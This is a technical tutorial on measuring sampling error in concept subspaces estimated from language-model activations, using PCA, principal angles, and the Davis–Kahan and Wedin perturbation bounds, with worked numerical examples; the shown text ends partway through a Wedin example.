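# Sampling error in estimated concept subspaces: Davis–Kahan and Wedin bounds, bootstrap and split-half checks

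## Concept subspaces, eigenvalues and principal angles

A concept subspace is the space spanned by a few directions in a language model's internal activations that researchers take to represent a concept, such as the language of a text or the difference between complying with a request and refusing it. Researchers estimate these directions from example prompts, and a second batch of prompts would give somewhat different ones. This sampling error matters most when comparing subspaces. If the estimated subspaces at layers 10 and 20 differ, the model may represent the concept differently at the two layers, or the difference may be only sampling error. The Davis–Kahan and Wedin theorems from matrix theory bound this error, and resampling the prompts gives an empirical estimate of it.

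### Activations and contrast pairs

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of p numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The number p is the model's hidden size, which is 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. Each activation is a point in p-dimensional space.

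According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in a model's representation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, treat any factor of variation that can change in isolation as a concept. Changing "king" to "queen" changes gender but not rank, and changing "man" to "woman" also changes gender, so if gender has a direction, the two difference vectors should be parallel. In real activations these differences vary in direction, so many researchers keep several directions for each concept. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, define a concept subspace as the span of a set of basis vectors, meaning every sum of scaled copies of those vectors. They point out that any subspace meets this definition. The estimation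 method therefore determines which subspace is used to represent a concept.

Concept subspaces are usually estimated from contrast pairs, each made of two prompts that differ in one concept. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) generated 100 requests in each of five categories that a model ought to refuse, including phishing and piracy. They put every request into two templates, one telling the model to comply and the other telling it to follow safety policies strictly. They then recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and subtracted one from the other to get a contrast vector. The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the topic of the request. From n pairs, this gives n contrast vectors d₁, …, dₙ, each with p entries. In this study n is at most 100 per category, while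 p is several thousand.

### Estimating the directions

The simplest estimate is the difference-of-means direction, which is the average contrast vector d̄ = (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n, usually scaled to length one. Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that d̄ gives the smallest mean squared error when a single vector is added to every negative activation to match its positive partner. Subtracting the mean of the negative examples from the mean of the positive examples gives the same direction without pairing, and also works for groups of unequal size, as in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025).

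One direction cannot describe contrast vectors that vary in several ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which they vary most, and it starts from their covariance matrix. This is a p × p table. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one coordinate, and each entry off the diagonal measures how far two coordinates rise and fall together. For contrast vectors with only three coordinates it might be:

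```
        5   2   0
  Σ  =  2   5   0
        0   0   2
```

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it stretches. Multiplying Σ by (1, 1, 0) gives (7, 7, 0), so (1, 1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 7. The other two eigenvectors are (1, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 3, and (0, 0, 1), with eigenvalue 2. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue is the variance of the contrast vectors along that direction. The top k principal components are the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₖ, and they span a k-dimensional concept subspace.

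The eigengap λₖ − λₖ₊₁ is the last eigenvalue kept minus the first one left out, so it depends on k. Keeping one direction here gives an eigengap of 7 − 3 = 4, and keeping two gives 3 − 2 = 1. With k = 2, the direction (1, −1, 0) is a trailing direction, meaning that it is kept even though the data vary only a little more along it than along the direction left out.

Software often skips the covariance matrix and works directly on the contrast vectors, stacked as the rows of an n × p matrix with their mean subtracted. Singular values take the place of eigenvalues here, because a matrix that is not square has no eigenvalues. They are the factors by which the matrix stretches a set of mutually orthogonal directions. The largest is the operator norm, the most the matrix can stretch any vector of length one. Squaring a singular value and dividing by n gives an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix,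 so with 100 pairs an eigenvalue of 7 corresponds to a singular value of √700, about 26.5.

### What centring removes

Covariance measures variation around the mean, so PCA ordinarily begins by subtracting the mean d̄ from every contrast vector, which removes the average effect of the concept. Suppose the contrast vectors with covariance Σ above have mean (0, 0, 4). The difference-of-means direction is then the third axis, while the top two principal components span the plane of the first two coordinates. This two-dimensional "concept subspace" is orthogonal to the difference-of-means direction, so it misses the average effect. Without the subtraction, PCA uses Σ + d̄d̄ᵀ. The bottom-right entry becomes 2 + 16 = 18, and the third axis becomes the leading component.

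Im and Li consider the limiting case where every contrast vector is identical. The average recovers the vector perfectly, while the first principal component is undefined because the contrast vectors do not vary. They also saw the effect in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. For prompts about corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), the positive and negative activations differed along a direction nearly orthogonal to the first principal component of the differences. Adding the PCA vector to the model's activations gave 68% accuracy on held-out multiple-choice questions, compared with 90% for the average difference.

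*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* avoids this by multiplying each contrast vector by +1 or −1 at random before PCA, which brings the mean close to zero, so centring removes little. An option in the steering software *EasySteer* (2025) instead subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its members. This leaves half the contrast vector and its negative, whose mean is exactly zero, and PCA on these gives the same directions as uncentred PCA on the contrast vectors. Sharma and colleagues centre on purpose, so that their components reflect how the contrasts vary and ignore the shared offset. Either choice is defensible, but two studies that both report "principal components of the contrast vectors" may have estimated different things.

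### Concepts with more than two values

Pairs are an awkward fit for a concept with many values, such as language. One alternative is to average the activations within each class, subtract the common centre of these class means, and take the span of the results. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) did this with mathematics problems in eleven languages. Eleven means yield at most ten directions, for the same reason that three points always lie in one plane. The paper's second estimator subtracts from each translation the mean over all translations of that problem, scales the remainders to length one and applies PCA. Because it keeps the individual problems, it can yield more than ten directions. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, its top ten directions captured 47.9% of the variation between translations, and its top hundred captured 74.0%.

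Estimators can also disagree in ways that more data would not fix. Naowarat and colleagues compared a linear classifier with LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, on gender and profession in the language model BERT. The two methods found distinct subspaces, and a classifier could predict the concept from either one as well as from the full activation. Sampling error therefore becomes relevant to a comparison between layers or contexts only when the estimator, the centring and k are held fixed.

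### Population, sample and notation

Population quantities are those that unlimited prompts from the same source would give. Sample estimates, marked with a hat, come from n prompts. The population covariance is Σ, and its estimate Σ̂ is the average of (dᵢ − d̄)(dᵢ − d̄)ᵀ over the n pairs, where the superscript T turns a column into a row, so each product is a p × p table. The error matrix is E = Σ̂ − Σ.

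| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | hidden size, the number of entries in an activation |
| n | number of contrast pairs |
| k | number of directions in the concept subspace |
| Σ, Σ̂ | population covariance of the contrast vectors, and its estimate |
| E | the error, Σ̂ − Σ |
| ‖E‖ | operator norm of E, its largest singular value |
| λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … | eigenvalues of Σ in descending order |
| V, V̂ | p × k matrices whose columns are the top k eigenvectors of Σ and of Σ̂ |

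Chen, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Methods for Data Science*, treat the observed matrix as the matrix of interest plus an error, and the problem is to bound the error's effect on the eigenvectors. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, explain that the eigenvectors of the sample matrix Σ̂ approximate those of the population matrix Σ when the two matrices are close and the relevant eigenvalues are well separated.

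"Unlimited prompts from the same source" is meant literally. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 and Gemini write the requests by imitating a few examples, so their population is whatever those two systems would go on writing. E does not include the difference between that population and what real users ask. Standard estimates of ‖E‖ also assume independent draws, and prompts generated this way may not be independent. The derivation in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) includes the same caveat about transformer activations.

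### Principal angles

Principal angles measure how far V̂ is from V, or how far one estimated subspace is from another. Subtracting the matrices does not measure this, because the same plane has infinitely many orthonormal bases (sets of mutually orthogonal vectors of length one), and two of them can look nothing alike. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way among vectors orthogonal to those already chosen, which gives k angles in ascending order. Their cosines are the singular values of the k × k matrix VᵀW, where W is an orthonormal basis of the second subspace.

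In a three-dimensional example, plane A has basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and plane B has basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). The matrix of dot products between the two bases has 1 and 0.8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the cosines of the principal angles are 1 and 0.8, and the angles are 0° and about 37°. Rotating the basis of B within its plane would change the entries of this matrix but not its singular values, which are the cosines. At least one angle is always zero in three dimensions because two planes through the origin share a line, but in 4,096 dimensions two planes can be orthogonal to each other.

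Two summaries of these angles are common in the literature. The sin-theta distance is a norm of the sines. In operator norm it is the sine of the largest angle, 0.6 in the example, and it equals the operator norm of the difference between the projection matrices VVᵀ and WWᵀ. These matrices do not depend on the choice of basis. In Frobenius norm the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared sines. The overlap is the mean squared cosine, here (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82. It equals 1 − d²/k, where d is the sin-theta distance in Frobenius norm.

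The sin-theta distance in operator norm depends only on the worst-aligned direction, while the overlap averages over all directions. If two ten-dimensional subspaces share nine directions and are orthogonal in the tenth, the distance is 1, its maximum, but the overlap is 0.9.

Published comparisons summarize principal angles in different ways, so their numbers are not interchangeable. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the mean squared cosine to measure overlap between subspaces from different contexts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports the mean cosine, which would be 0.9 for planes A and B, where the mean squared cosine is 0.82. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports the median angle when comparing subspaces across the layers of Gemma 2 2B.

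All of these angles also assume the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues show that applying an invertible linear map to a model's output-word vectors, and a compensating map to its context vectors, can change the angles between concept directions while leaving every predicted probability unchanged. The angles therefore depend on the particular coordinates in which the model stores its activations.

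### When two estimates differ

Most studies compare their overlaps with chance. *Keep It CALM* (2026) gives the expected overlap of two independent random k-dimensional subspaces as k/p. For k = 2 and p = 4,096 that is about 0.0005, and Sharma and colleagues measured the same value for random planes in Llama-3-8B. Their refusal categories had an average overlap of 0.667 in that model, far above chance, so the categories share directions. The comparison with chance does not show whether the overlap is below 1 because the categories differ or because each estimate came from at most 100 pairs.

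The matrix Σ from earlier shows how large the second effect can be. Its eigenvalues are 7, 3 and 2, and with k = 2 the true subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates. Suppose sampling error adds 0.35 and −0.35 to the first two entries of the third column, and of the third row, where Σ has zeros. The operator norm of this error is 0.5, which is small compared with the leading eigenvalue. The first estimated direction does not change, but the second turns 22.5° towards the third axis. A second sample with the signs reversed turns it 22.5° the other way. The second principal angle between the two estimated planes is then 45°, which gives a sin-theta distance of 0.71 and an overlap of 0.75, although both samples came from the same population. If the second eigenvalue were 6 instead of 3, the same errors would leave the planes 14° apart.

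Sample size can also affect k. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) sets k to the smallest number of directions that accounts for 98% of the sum of squared singular values. Its stability checks are consistent with small samples keeping noisy directions that larger samples drop. These extra directions come last in the ordering, where the eigenvalues are closest together, but they count as much in the overlap as the leading ones. Some of the difference between two estimated subspaces may therefore come from having few prompts.

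## How the Davis–Kahan theorem ties error to the eigengap

An error matrix E with operator norm 0.5 turned a trailing direction by 22.5° when the eigengap was 1, but by only 7° when it was 4. The Davis–Kahan theorem extends this relationship to any number of dimensions by bounding the rotation of a subspace by the size of the error divided by a gap between eigenvalues. Several versions of the theorem exist, which differ in the gap they use and in how much they overstate the rotation.

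### Stable eigenvalues, unstable eigenvectors

Eigenvalues are easier to bound than eigenvectors. By Weyl's inequality, |λ̂ᵢ − λᵢ| ≤ ‖E‖ for every i, where λ̂ᵢ and λᵢ are the i-th largest eigenvalues of Σ̂ and Σ. This holds for λ₁ because λ₁ is the maximum variance along any unit vector, and E changes the variance along each unit vector by at most ‖E‖. A similar argument over subspaces covers the other eigenvalues. In the example, the error moves the eigenvalues 3 and 2 to about 3.2 and 1.8, within the bound of 0.5.

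Eigenvectors have no such guarantee. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two matrices, where ε can be any number between 0 and 1:

```
        1+ε    0              1   ε
  Σ  =                  Σ̂  =
         0    1−ε             ε   1
```

Σ and Σ̂ both have eigenvalues 1 + ε and 1 − ε, so comparing their eigenvalues does not reveal the error. But the top eigenvector of Σ is (1, 0), while that of Σ̂ points along (1, 1), 45° away however small ε is. The error has operator norm √2·ε and the eigengap is 2ε, so their ratio stays at about 0.71 as ε shrinks.

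### The 1970 theorem

Chandler Davis and William Kahan published the theorem in 1970, in a paper that they had already cited in a six-page note, *Some new bounds on perturbation of subspaces* (1969). Its core is an identity for one pair of directions. Take a true direction vᵢ that belongs in the concept subspace and an estimated direction v̂ⱼ that the estimate leaves out. With a perfect estimate the two would be orthogonal. Because v̂ⱼ is an eigenvector of Σ̂, the product v̂ⱼᵀΣ̂vᵢ equals λ̂ⱼ·v̂ⱼᵀvᵢ. Because vᵢ is an eigenvector of Σ, v̂ⱼᵀΣvᵢ equals λᵢ·v̂ⱼᵀvᵢ. Subtracting one from the other gives

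```
  v̂ⱼᵀvᵢ  =  v̂ⱼᵀE vᵢ / (λ̂ⱼ − λᵢ)
```

The numerator measures how strongly the error couples the two directions, and is at most ‖E‖. The denominator is a sample eigenvalue minus a population eigenvalue. A true direction therefore falls partly outside the estimated subspace when the error couples it to a direction with nearly the same eigenvalue.

Chen and colleagues prove the full theorem by treating all the pairs at once. Let V̂⊥ be the matrix whose columns are the left-out estimated eigenvectors, and let θ be the largest principal angle between the true and the estimated subspace. The operator norm of V̂⊥ᵀV is sin θ. The identity becomes

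```
  V̂⊥ᵀ E V  =  Λ̂⊥ (V̂⊥ᵀV) − (V̂⊥ᵀV) Λ
```

where Λ holds the kept population eigenvalues on its diagonal and Λ̂⊥ holds the left-out sample eigenvalues. For a covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues are never negative, the last term has norm at least λₖ·sin θ and the term before it has norm at most λ̂ₖ₊₁·sin θ. Their difference therefore has norm at least (λₖ − λ̂ₖ₊₁)·sin θ, and it cannot exceed ‖EV‖. For the top k directions this gives

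```
  sin θ  ≤  ‖EV‖ / δ  ≤  ‖E‖ / δ ,      δ = λₖ − λ̂ₖ₊₁ ,  provided δ > 0
```

Davis and Kahan used the smaller numerator, which measures only the error's effect on the kept directions. Statisticians usually replace it with the size of the full error because that is easier to estimate.

Yu and colleagues state the theorem for any consecutive block of eigenvectors, from number r to number s. In their version, δ is the smallest distance from the interval [λₛ, λᵣ] to the sample eigenvalues outside the block, which lie at or below λ̂ₛ₊₁ or at or above λ̂ᵣ₋₁. If the block includes the first or last eigenvector, the convention is λ̂₀ = +∞ and λ̂ₚ₊₁ = −∞. Both the 2014 preprint and the published paper misprint this definition. The preprint has λ̂ₛ₋₁ and λ̂ᵣ₊₁ in place of λ̂ₛ₊₁ and λ̂ᵣ₋₁. The published paper corrects the indices but gives the two infinities the wrong signs, which would make δ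 zero for every top-k subspace.

The condition δ > 0 is awkward because δ mixes population and sample eigenvalues, so it can fail for one sample and hold for the next even when the population eigenvalues are far apart. Yu and colleagues give an example in which Σ is diagonal with entries 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, and Σ̂ is diagonal with entries 54, 37, 32, 23 and 21. Suppose the subspace of interest is spanned by the second, third and fourth eigenvectors. Their population eigenvalues span the interval [20, 40], which contains the left-out sample eigenvalue 21, so δ is zero and the theorem gives no bound. The true and estimated subspaces are still identical, since both matrices have the coordinate axes as eigenvectors in the same order.

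### A bound that uses only the population eigengap

Weyl's inequality removes the sample eigenvalue from the denominator. Write g for the population eigengap λₖ − λₖ₊₁. The left-out sample eigenvalue λ̂ₖ₊₁ is at most λₖ₊₁ + ‖E‖, so δ is at least g − ‖E‖. If ‖E‖ is no more than half of g, then δ is at least g/2, and the theorem gives

```
  sin θ  ≤  2‖E‖ / g
```

If ‖E‖ is more than half of g, the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the inequality holds trivially, because no sine exceeds 1. The bound therefore needs no condition on the sample. When ‖E‖ is below about 29% of the eigengap, a corollary by Chen and colleagues reduces the factor of 2 to √2.

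Removing the sample eigenvalue makes the bound looser. In the example with eigenvalues 7, 3 and 2, the true sine is 0.38. The mixed gap is 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, and the 1970 theorem gives a bound of about 0.41. The simpler bound uses the population eigengap of 1 and gives 2 × 0.5/1 = 1, which excludes nothing, since a sine can't exceed 1. When the second eigenvalue is 6 instead of 3, the simpler bound is 0.25 and the true sine is 0.12.

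A researcher with one set of prompts has only estimates of λₖ and λₖ₊₁. The theorem holds for any two symmetric matrices, so Σ and Σ̂ can be swapped. Seelmann (2013) points out in *Notes on the sin 2Θ theorem* that a condition on the perturbed matrix yields the corresponding bound. The denominator then becomes the sample eigengap λ̂ₖ − λ̂ₖ₊₁, which is 1.4 in the example and gives a bound of 0.71. The sample eigengap may exceed the true one by up to 2‖E‖, but the inequality still holds. The only remaining unknown is ‖E‖, whose typical size depends on n and p.

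### The Frobenius version and its proof

The bounds so far limit only the largest angle. Yu and colleagues bound the sin-theta distance in Frobenius norm, which combines all k angles. For the top k directions their result is

```
  ‖sin Θ‖_F  ≤  2 · min( √k·‖E‖ , ‖E‖_F ) / g
```

Here Θ is the set of principal angles, and ‖E‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of E. Yu and colleagues outline the proof in three steps, taking one estimated eigenvector at a time.

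1. Split each estimated direction v̂ⱼ into a part inside the true subspace and a residual rⱼ orthogonal to it. The squared lengths of the k residuals add up to ‖sin Θ‖_F².
2. Multiply by the matrix λⱼI − Σ, where I is the identity matrix. The residual consists only of left-out eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues differ from λⱼ by at least g, so the multiplication stretches it by a factor of at least g. The other part of v̂ⱼ stays inside the true subspace, and adding it back can only lengthen the result. Hence g·‖rⱼ‖ ≤ ‖(λⱼI − Σ)v̂ⱼ‖.
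3. Since Σ̂v̂ⱼ = λ̂ⱼv̂ⱼ, the vector (λⱼI − Σ)v̂ⱼ equals Ev̂ⱼ − (λ̂ⱼ − λⱼ)v̂ⱼ. The first term has length at most ‖E‖ by the definition of the operator norm, and the second by Weyl's inequality.

Each residual therefore has length at most 2‖E‖/g, and combining k of them gives the factor √k in the bound. The Wielandt–Hoffman theorem, which bounds the sum of all squared eigenvalue shifts, gives the version with ‖E‖_F. The factor k cancels when the bound is written in terms of overlap, so the overlap between the true and estimated subspaces is at least 1 − (2‖E‖/g)². In the case with eigengap 4, this guarantees an overlap of at least 0.94, and the actual overlap is 0.99.

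The choice between the two numerators matters in high dimensions. A matrix with p = 4,096 can have a Frobenius norm up to 64 times its operator norm, whereas √k is only 3.2 for ten directions. Yu and colleagues simulated data from a covariance matrix with ten strong directions and used an estimator that shrinks entries far from the diagonal towards zero. With 2,000 samples, doubling p from 2,000 to 4,000 raised the older theorem's median bound, which uses the Frobenius norm, from 7.20 to 10.2. The median of their own bound barely changed, going from 1.92 to 1.90.

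The results were much worse with the ordinary sample covariance. In 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 samples of 200 coordinates, ten directions had variance 2 and the rest had variance 1. The median true distance was 1.80. The new bound had a median of 7.30 and the older one a median of 376, and in 25 datasets the older theorem gave no bound because δ was zero. The new bound was smaller every time, but neither was informative at these medians, since the distance between two ten-dimensional subspaces cannot exceed √10, or about 3.16. The bounds failed because, at this ratio of p to n, the largest sample eigenvalue among the weak directions tends to about 2.09, which is higher than the true variance of the strong ones.

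The same paper extends the result to matrices that are not square, such as a matrix A whose rows are contrast vectors. The right singular vectors of A are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, and those of a measured version Â are the eigenvectors of ÂᵀÂ, so the bound for symmetric matrices applies to these products. The gap becomes σₖ² − σₖ₊₁², where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of A, and the numerator gains a factor of 2σ₁ + ‖Â − A‖. This factor makes the bound loose when the leading singular value is much larger than the others. With singular values 10, 2 and 1, k = 2 and an error of operator norm 0.1, the bound can reach 1.9, although the distance can be at most √2 and the error is only a tenth of the difference between the second and third singular values. Wedin's theorem avoids the factor by working with the singular values directly.

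### The exact answer in two dimensions

With two dimensions and k = 1, the worst rotation has an exact formula. Use the true eigenvectors as coordinate axes, so that Σ is diagonal with eigengap g. Let E have a and c on its diagonal and b off the diagonal. The angle φ between the true and the estimated top eigenvector then satisfies

```
  tan 2φ  =  2b / (g + a − c)  =  b / (g/2 + h) ,      h = (a − c)/2
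```

So 2φ is the direction in which the point (g/2 + h, b) lies when seen from the origin. Without error the point is at (g/2, 0) and the angle is zero. The error moves the point by √(h² + b²), which is at most ‖E‖, so the point can land anywhere in a disc of radius ‖E‖ around (g/2, 0). The line from the origin that leans furthest while still touching the disc is its tangent. It forms a right triangle whose hypotenuse is g/2 and whose side opposite the angle is ‖E‖, which gives

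```
  sin 2φ  =  2‖E‖ / g
```

as long as ‖E‖ is below g/2. With an eigengap of 1 and an error of 0.3, sin 2φ is 0.6 and the worst angle is 18.4°. The bound sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/g has the same 0.6 on its right-hand side but applies it to the angle itself, so it permits 36.9°.

For Σ with 3 and 2 on the diagonal, the worst error has a = −0.18, b = 0.24 and c = 0.18. The entry b couples the two directions, and a and c narrow the difference between their variances. An error of the same size that only couples the directions turns the eigenvector by 15.5°.

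| ‖E‖ as a fraction of the eigengap | Largest possible angle | Angle permitted by sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8° | 11.5° |
| 0.2 | 11.8° | 23.6° |
| 0.3 | 18.4° | 36.9° |
| 0.4 | 26.6° | 53.1° |
| just under 0.5 | 45° | 90° |

When ‖E‖ exceeds half the eigengap, the disc contains the origin and any rotation is possible, including a complete exchange of the two directions. Yu and colleagues use such an exchange to show that the constant 2 in their theorem cannot be smaller. In the preprint's example, the true eigenvalue is 3 for the top d directions and 1 for all the others. Sampling error lowers the 3s to slightly below 2 and raises d of the 1s to exactly 2, so the estimated top d directions are orthogonal to the true ones. The error is just over 1, half the eigengap of 2, and the bound is just above the true distance. The published version makes the same point for a block of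 middle eigenvectors, with true eigenvalues 5, 3 and 1.

Their other example is a small rotation. Rotating a matrix with eigenvalues 3 and 1 by an angle whose sine is ε changes the matrix by an error of norm 2ε. The bound is then 2ε, twice the true sine, as in the upper rows of the table. The constant 2 is therefore necessary for errors near half the eigengap but about twice as large as needed for small errors.

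### The sin 2Θ theorem

The two-dimensional formula also holds in higher dimensions, as an upper limit on the rotation. The 1970 paper contains a second result, the sin 2Θ theorem, which gives sin 2θ ≤ 2‖E‖/g for the top k directions, with only the population eigengap in the denominator. Seelmann retraces the proof, which uses a reflection K that leaves every vector in the estimated subspace unchanged and reverses every vector orthogonal to it. Applying K on both sides of Σ̂ leaves Σ̂ unchanged, so KΣK differs from Σ only by E − KEK, whose norm is at most 2‖E‖. The top subspace of KΣK is the reflection of the true one, at an angle of 2θ from it. Applying the original theorem to Σ and KΣK gives the result, because the two matrices have the same eigenvalues and the mixed gap therefore equals g.

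The sine of 2θ is small when θ is near 90° as well as when it is near 0°. If 2‖E‖/g is 0.6, the theorem allows angles up to 18.4° but also angles above 71.6°. Yu and colleagues know of no applications of the theorem in statistics. They consider it of little use to statisticians, who would need to know beforehand that the angle is below 45°.

For errors smaller than half the eigengap, a continuity argument supplies the missing knowledge. Imagine increasing the error gradually from zero to E. The estimated subspace starts at the true one and moves without jumps, and its largest angle can never equal 45°, because sin 2θ stays below 1 throughout. Seelmann (2017), in *Semidefinite perturbations in the subspace perturbation problem*, gives the resulting bound, which is sharp:

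```
  θ  ≤  ½ · arcsin( 2‖E‖ / g )  <  45° ,      provided ‖E‖ < g/2
```

For a single direction, Yu and colleagues' bound is informative only in this range, where the half-angle bound is always tighter. Their bound is still useful because it is simple and because ‖E‖_F may be much smaller than √k·‖E‖ when the error is concentrated in a few directions.

Seelmann's paper is mainly about errors that only add variance. For these, the permitted size of the error doubles to the full eigengap g, and the largest angle is at most ½·arcsin(‖E‖/g) whenever ‖E‖ < g. Sampling error overstates the variance in some directions and understates it in others, so this bound does not cover it. The bound does cover the error from skipping the centring step before PCA, which adds the matrix d̄d̄ᵀ to the covariance. The operator norm of this matrix is the squared length of the mean contrast vector. If the squared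 length is 0.49 and the eigengap is 1, skipping the centring turns the subspace by at most 14.7°.

### Blocks of eigenvectors and single vectors

A concept subspace can exclude the leading components. For example, a researcher might discard the first component as unrelated to the concept and keep the second to the fourth. The estimated subspace can then wrongly include some of the first component or some of the fifth. The denominator in Yu and colleagues' theorem is therefore the smaller of two gaps, λᵣ₋₁ − λᵣ above the block of components r to s and λₛ − λₛ₊₁ below it. If the subspace consists of the top k components, no component lies above it, so only the lower gap matters.

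Suppose the population eigenvalues are 10, 9.5, 6, 5.8 and 2, and the error has norm 0.4. The half-angle bound gives the following limits.

| Directions kept | Gap above | Gap below | Largest possible angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 | no guarantee |
| 1 and 2 | none | 3.5 | 6.6° |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.2 | no guarantee |
| 3 and 4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 6.6° |
| 2 to 4 | 0.5 | 3.8 | no guarantee |
| 1 to 4 | none | 3.8 | 6.1° |

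Directions 3 and 4 span a stable plane, although neither is stable alone. Near-equal eigenvalues inside a block do not make the subspace unstable, because the identity behind the theorem pairs each kept direction only with directions outside the block. An error that only couples directions 3 and 4 to each other, by 0.2, rotates both by about 32° within their plane and leaves the plane unchanged. If their eigenvalues were equal, there would be no unique pair of eigenvectors to estimate, because any two orthogonal directions in the plane would qualify.

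Yu and colleagues account for this freedom in a second inequality, which bounds the difference between V̂ and V after the best possible rotation of V̂'s columns and has an extra factor of √2. Without such a rotation, comparing "the third component" at two layers could show a large change even if the two subspaces coincide. Principal angles don't require this rotation, but they still depend on where the block ends. In this example, keeping three directions instead of four would reduce the eigengap from 3.8 to 0.2.

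### What a large bound means

All these inequalities bound the rotation that the worst error of a given size can cause. In Yu and colleagues' toy example, two diagonal matrices differ by an error of norm 11, which is larger than every population eigengap, but their subspaces are the same because the error changes only the variances along the true directions. A bound above 1 means the theorem cannot rule out a large rotation, but it is not evidence that one occurred.

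*Sharp error bounds for Ritz vectors and approximate singular vectors* (Nakatsukasa, 2018) gives tighter bounds than the Davis–Kahan theorem for approximate eigenvectors that numerical algorithms compute from a smaller version of a large matrix. The bounds use information that is available or easy to estimate in that setting, and they improve on Davis–Kahan by a factor that can be arbitrarily large. They can be informative even where the classical theorem cannot rule out that the approximate vector has no accuracy at all.

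A typical error can also turn the trailing direction substantially without being particularly aligned with it, because the error's couplings between that direction and all the left-out directions combine. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a two-dimensional subspace leaves out 4,094 directions. If the error couples the trailing direction to each of them by only 0.01, the combined coupling is 0.01 × √4,094, or about 0.64. With an eigengap of 1 and equal eigenvalues for all the left-out directions, that turns the trailing direction by about 26°.

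Small error bounds, by contrast, allow firm conclusions when comparing two subspaces. Largest principal angles obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between two estimated subspaces is at most the angle between the true ones plus the two estimation errors. If the theorem limits each error to 10° and the estimates from two layers are 50° apart, the true subspaces differ by at least 30°. If each limit is 25° or more, the true subspaces could be identical.

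## Wedin's theorem for class means and contrast matrices

The Davis–Kahan theorem compares two symmetric matrices, such as a covariance matrix and its estimate. Many concept subspaces come instead from a short, wide matrix whose rows are class means or average contrast vectors and whose columns are the p activation coordinates. This matrix is not square, so it has no eigenvectors. It does have singular vectors, and Wedin's theorem bounds how far noise can rotate them.

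### Paired singular vectors

Let A be an m × p matrix whose rows are m population mean contrasts. Each right singular vector vᵢ is a direction in activation space, and it is paired with a left singular vector uᵢ, which contains m weights, one for each contrast. The sum of the rows of A, weighted by uᵢ, is σᵢvᵢ, where σᵢ is the singular value. The top k right singular vectors span the concept subspace. The estimate from data is Â = A + Z, where Z contains the sampling error in each contrast.

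Wedin's *Perturbation Bounds in Connection with Singular Value Decomposition* (1972) bounds how much a small change in a matrix A affects the eigenspaces of AᵀA and AAᵀ, which are spanned by the right and left singular vectors of A. The Davis–Kahan theorem is a special case. Wedin's bound measures the strength of the noise separately on the left and right sides, and it uses a gap between singular values instead of eigenvalues (*Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data*, 2026).

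Wedin's theorem can also be needed when the original matrix is symmetric. Qing (2026), in *A Subsampled Davis-Kahan Bound for Large-Scale Eigenspace Estimation*, reduces computation by keeping a random subset of the columns of a symmetric matrix. The resulting matrix is rectangular, so the Davis–Kahan theorem no longer applies directly.

### The theorem and its factor of √2

Chen and colleagues state the theorem for the top k singular vectors on both sides. Let U and V hold the true left and right vectors, and let θ_U and θ_V be the largest principal angles between the true subspaces and their estimates. In terms of sines, the result is

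```
  max( sin θ_U , sin θ_V )  ≤  max( ‖ZᵀU‖ , ‖ZV‖ ) / ( σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖Z‖ ) ,

  provided ‖Z‖ < σₖ − σₖ₊₁
```

The printed theorem has an extra factor of √2 on the right because it bounds the operator norm of the difference between the two bases after the best possible rotation, rather than the sines. For single directions, this norm is the length of the difference between two unit vectors, which reaches √2 at 90°, where the sine is 1. The last line of the proof bounds the sines without the factor.

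The proof links the two sides through a pair of inequalities:

```
  sin θ_U  ≤  ( σ̂ₖ₊₁ · sin θ_V + ‖ZV‖ ) / σₖ
  sin θ_V  ≤  ( σ̂ₖ₊₁ · sin θ_U + ‖ZᵀU‖ ) / σₖ
```

An error on one side therefore affects the other. Replacing both sines with the larger one and solving gives a bound with σₖ − σ̂ₖ₊₁ in the denominator. Weyl's inequality also holds for singular values, so σ̂ₖ₊₁ is at most σₖ₊₁ + ‖Z‖. Substituting this upper bound gives the denominator in the theorem.

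### Three contrasts with 100 pairs each

Suppose A has three rows, one per contrast, with p = 4,096 and singular values 30, 12 and 4. Each row of Â is the average of 100 contrast vectors with independent noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1. The operator norm of a 3 × 4,096 matrix of independent unit noise is about √4,096 + √3 = 65.7, so ‖Z‖ is about 6.57.

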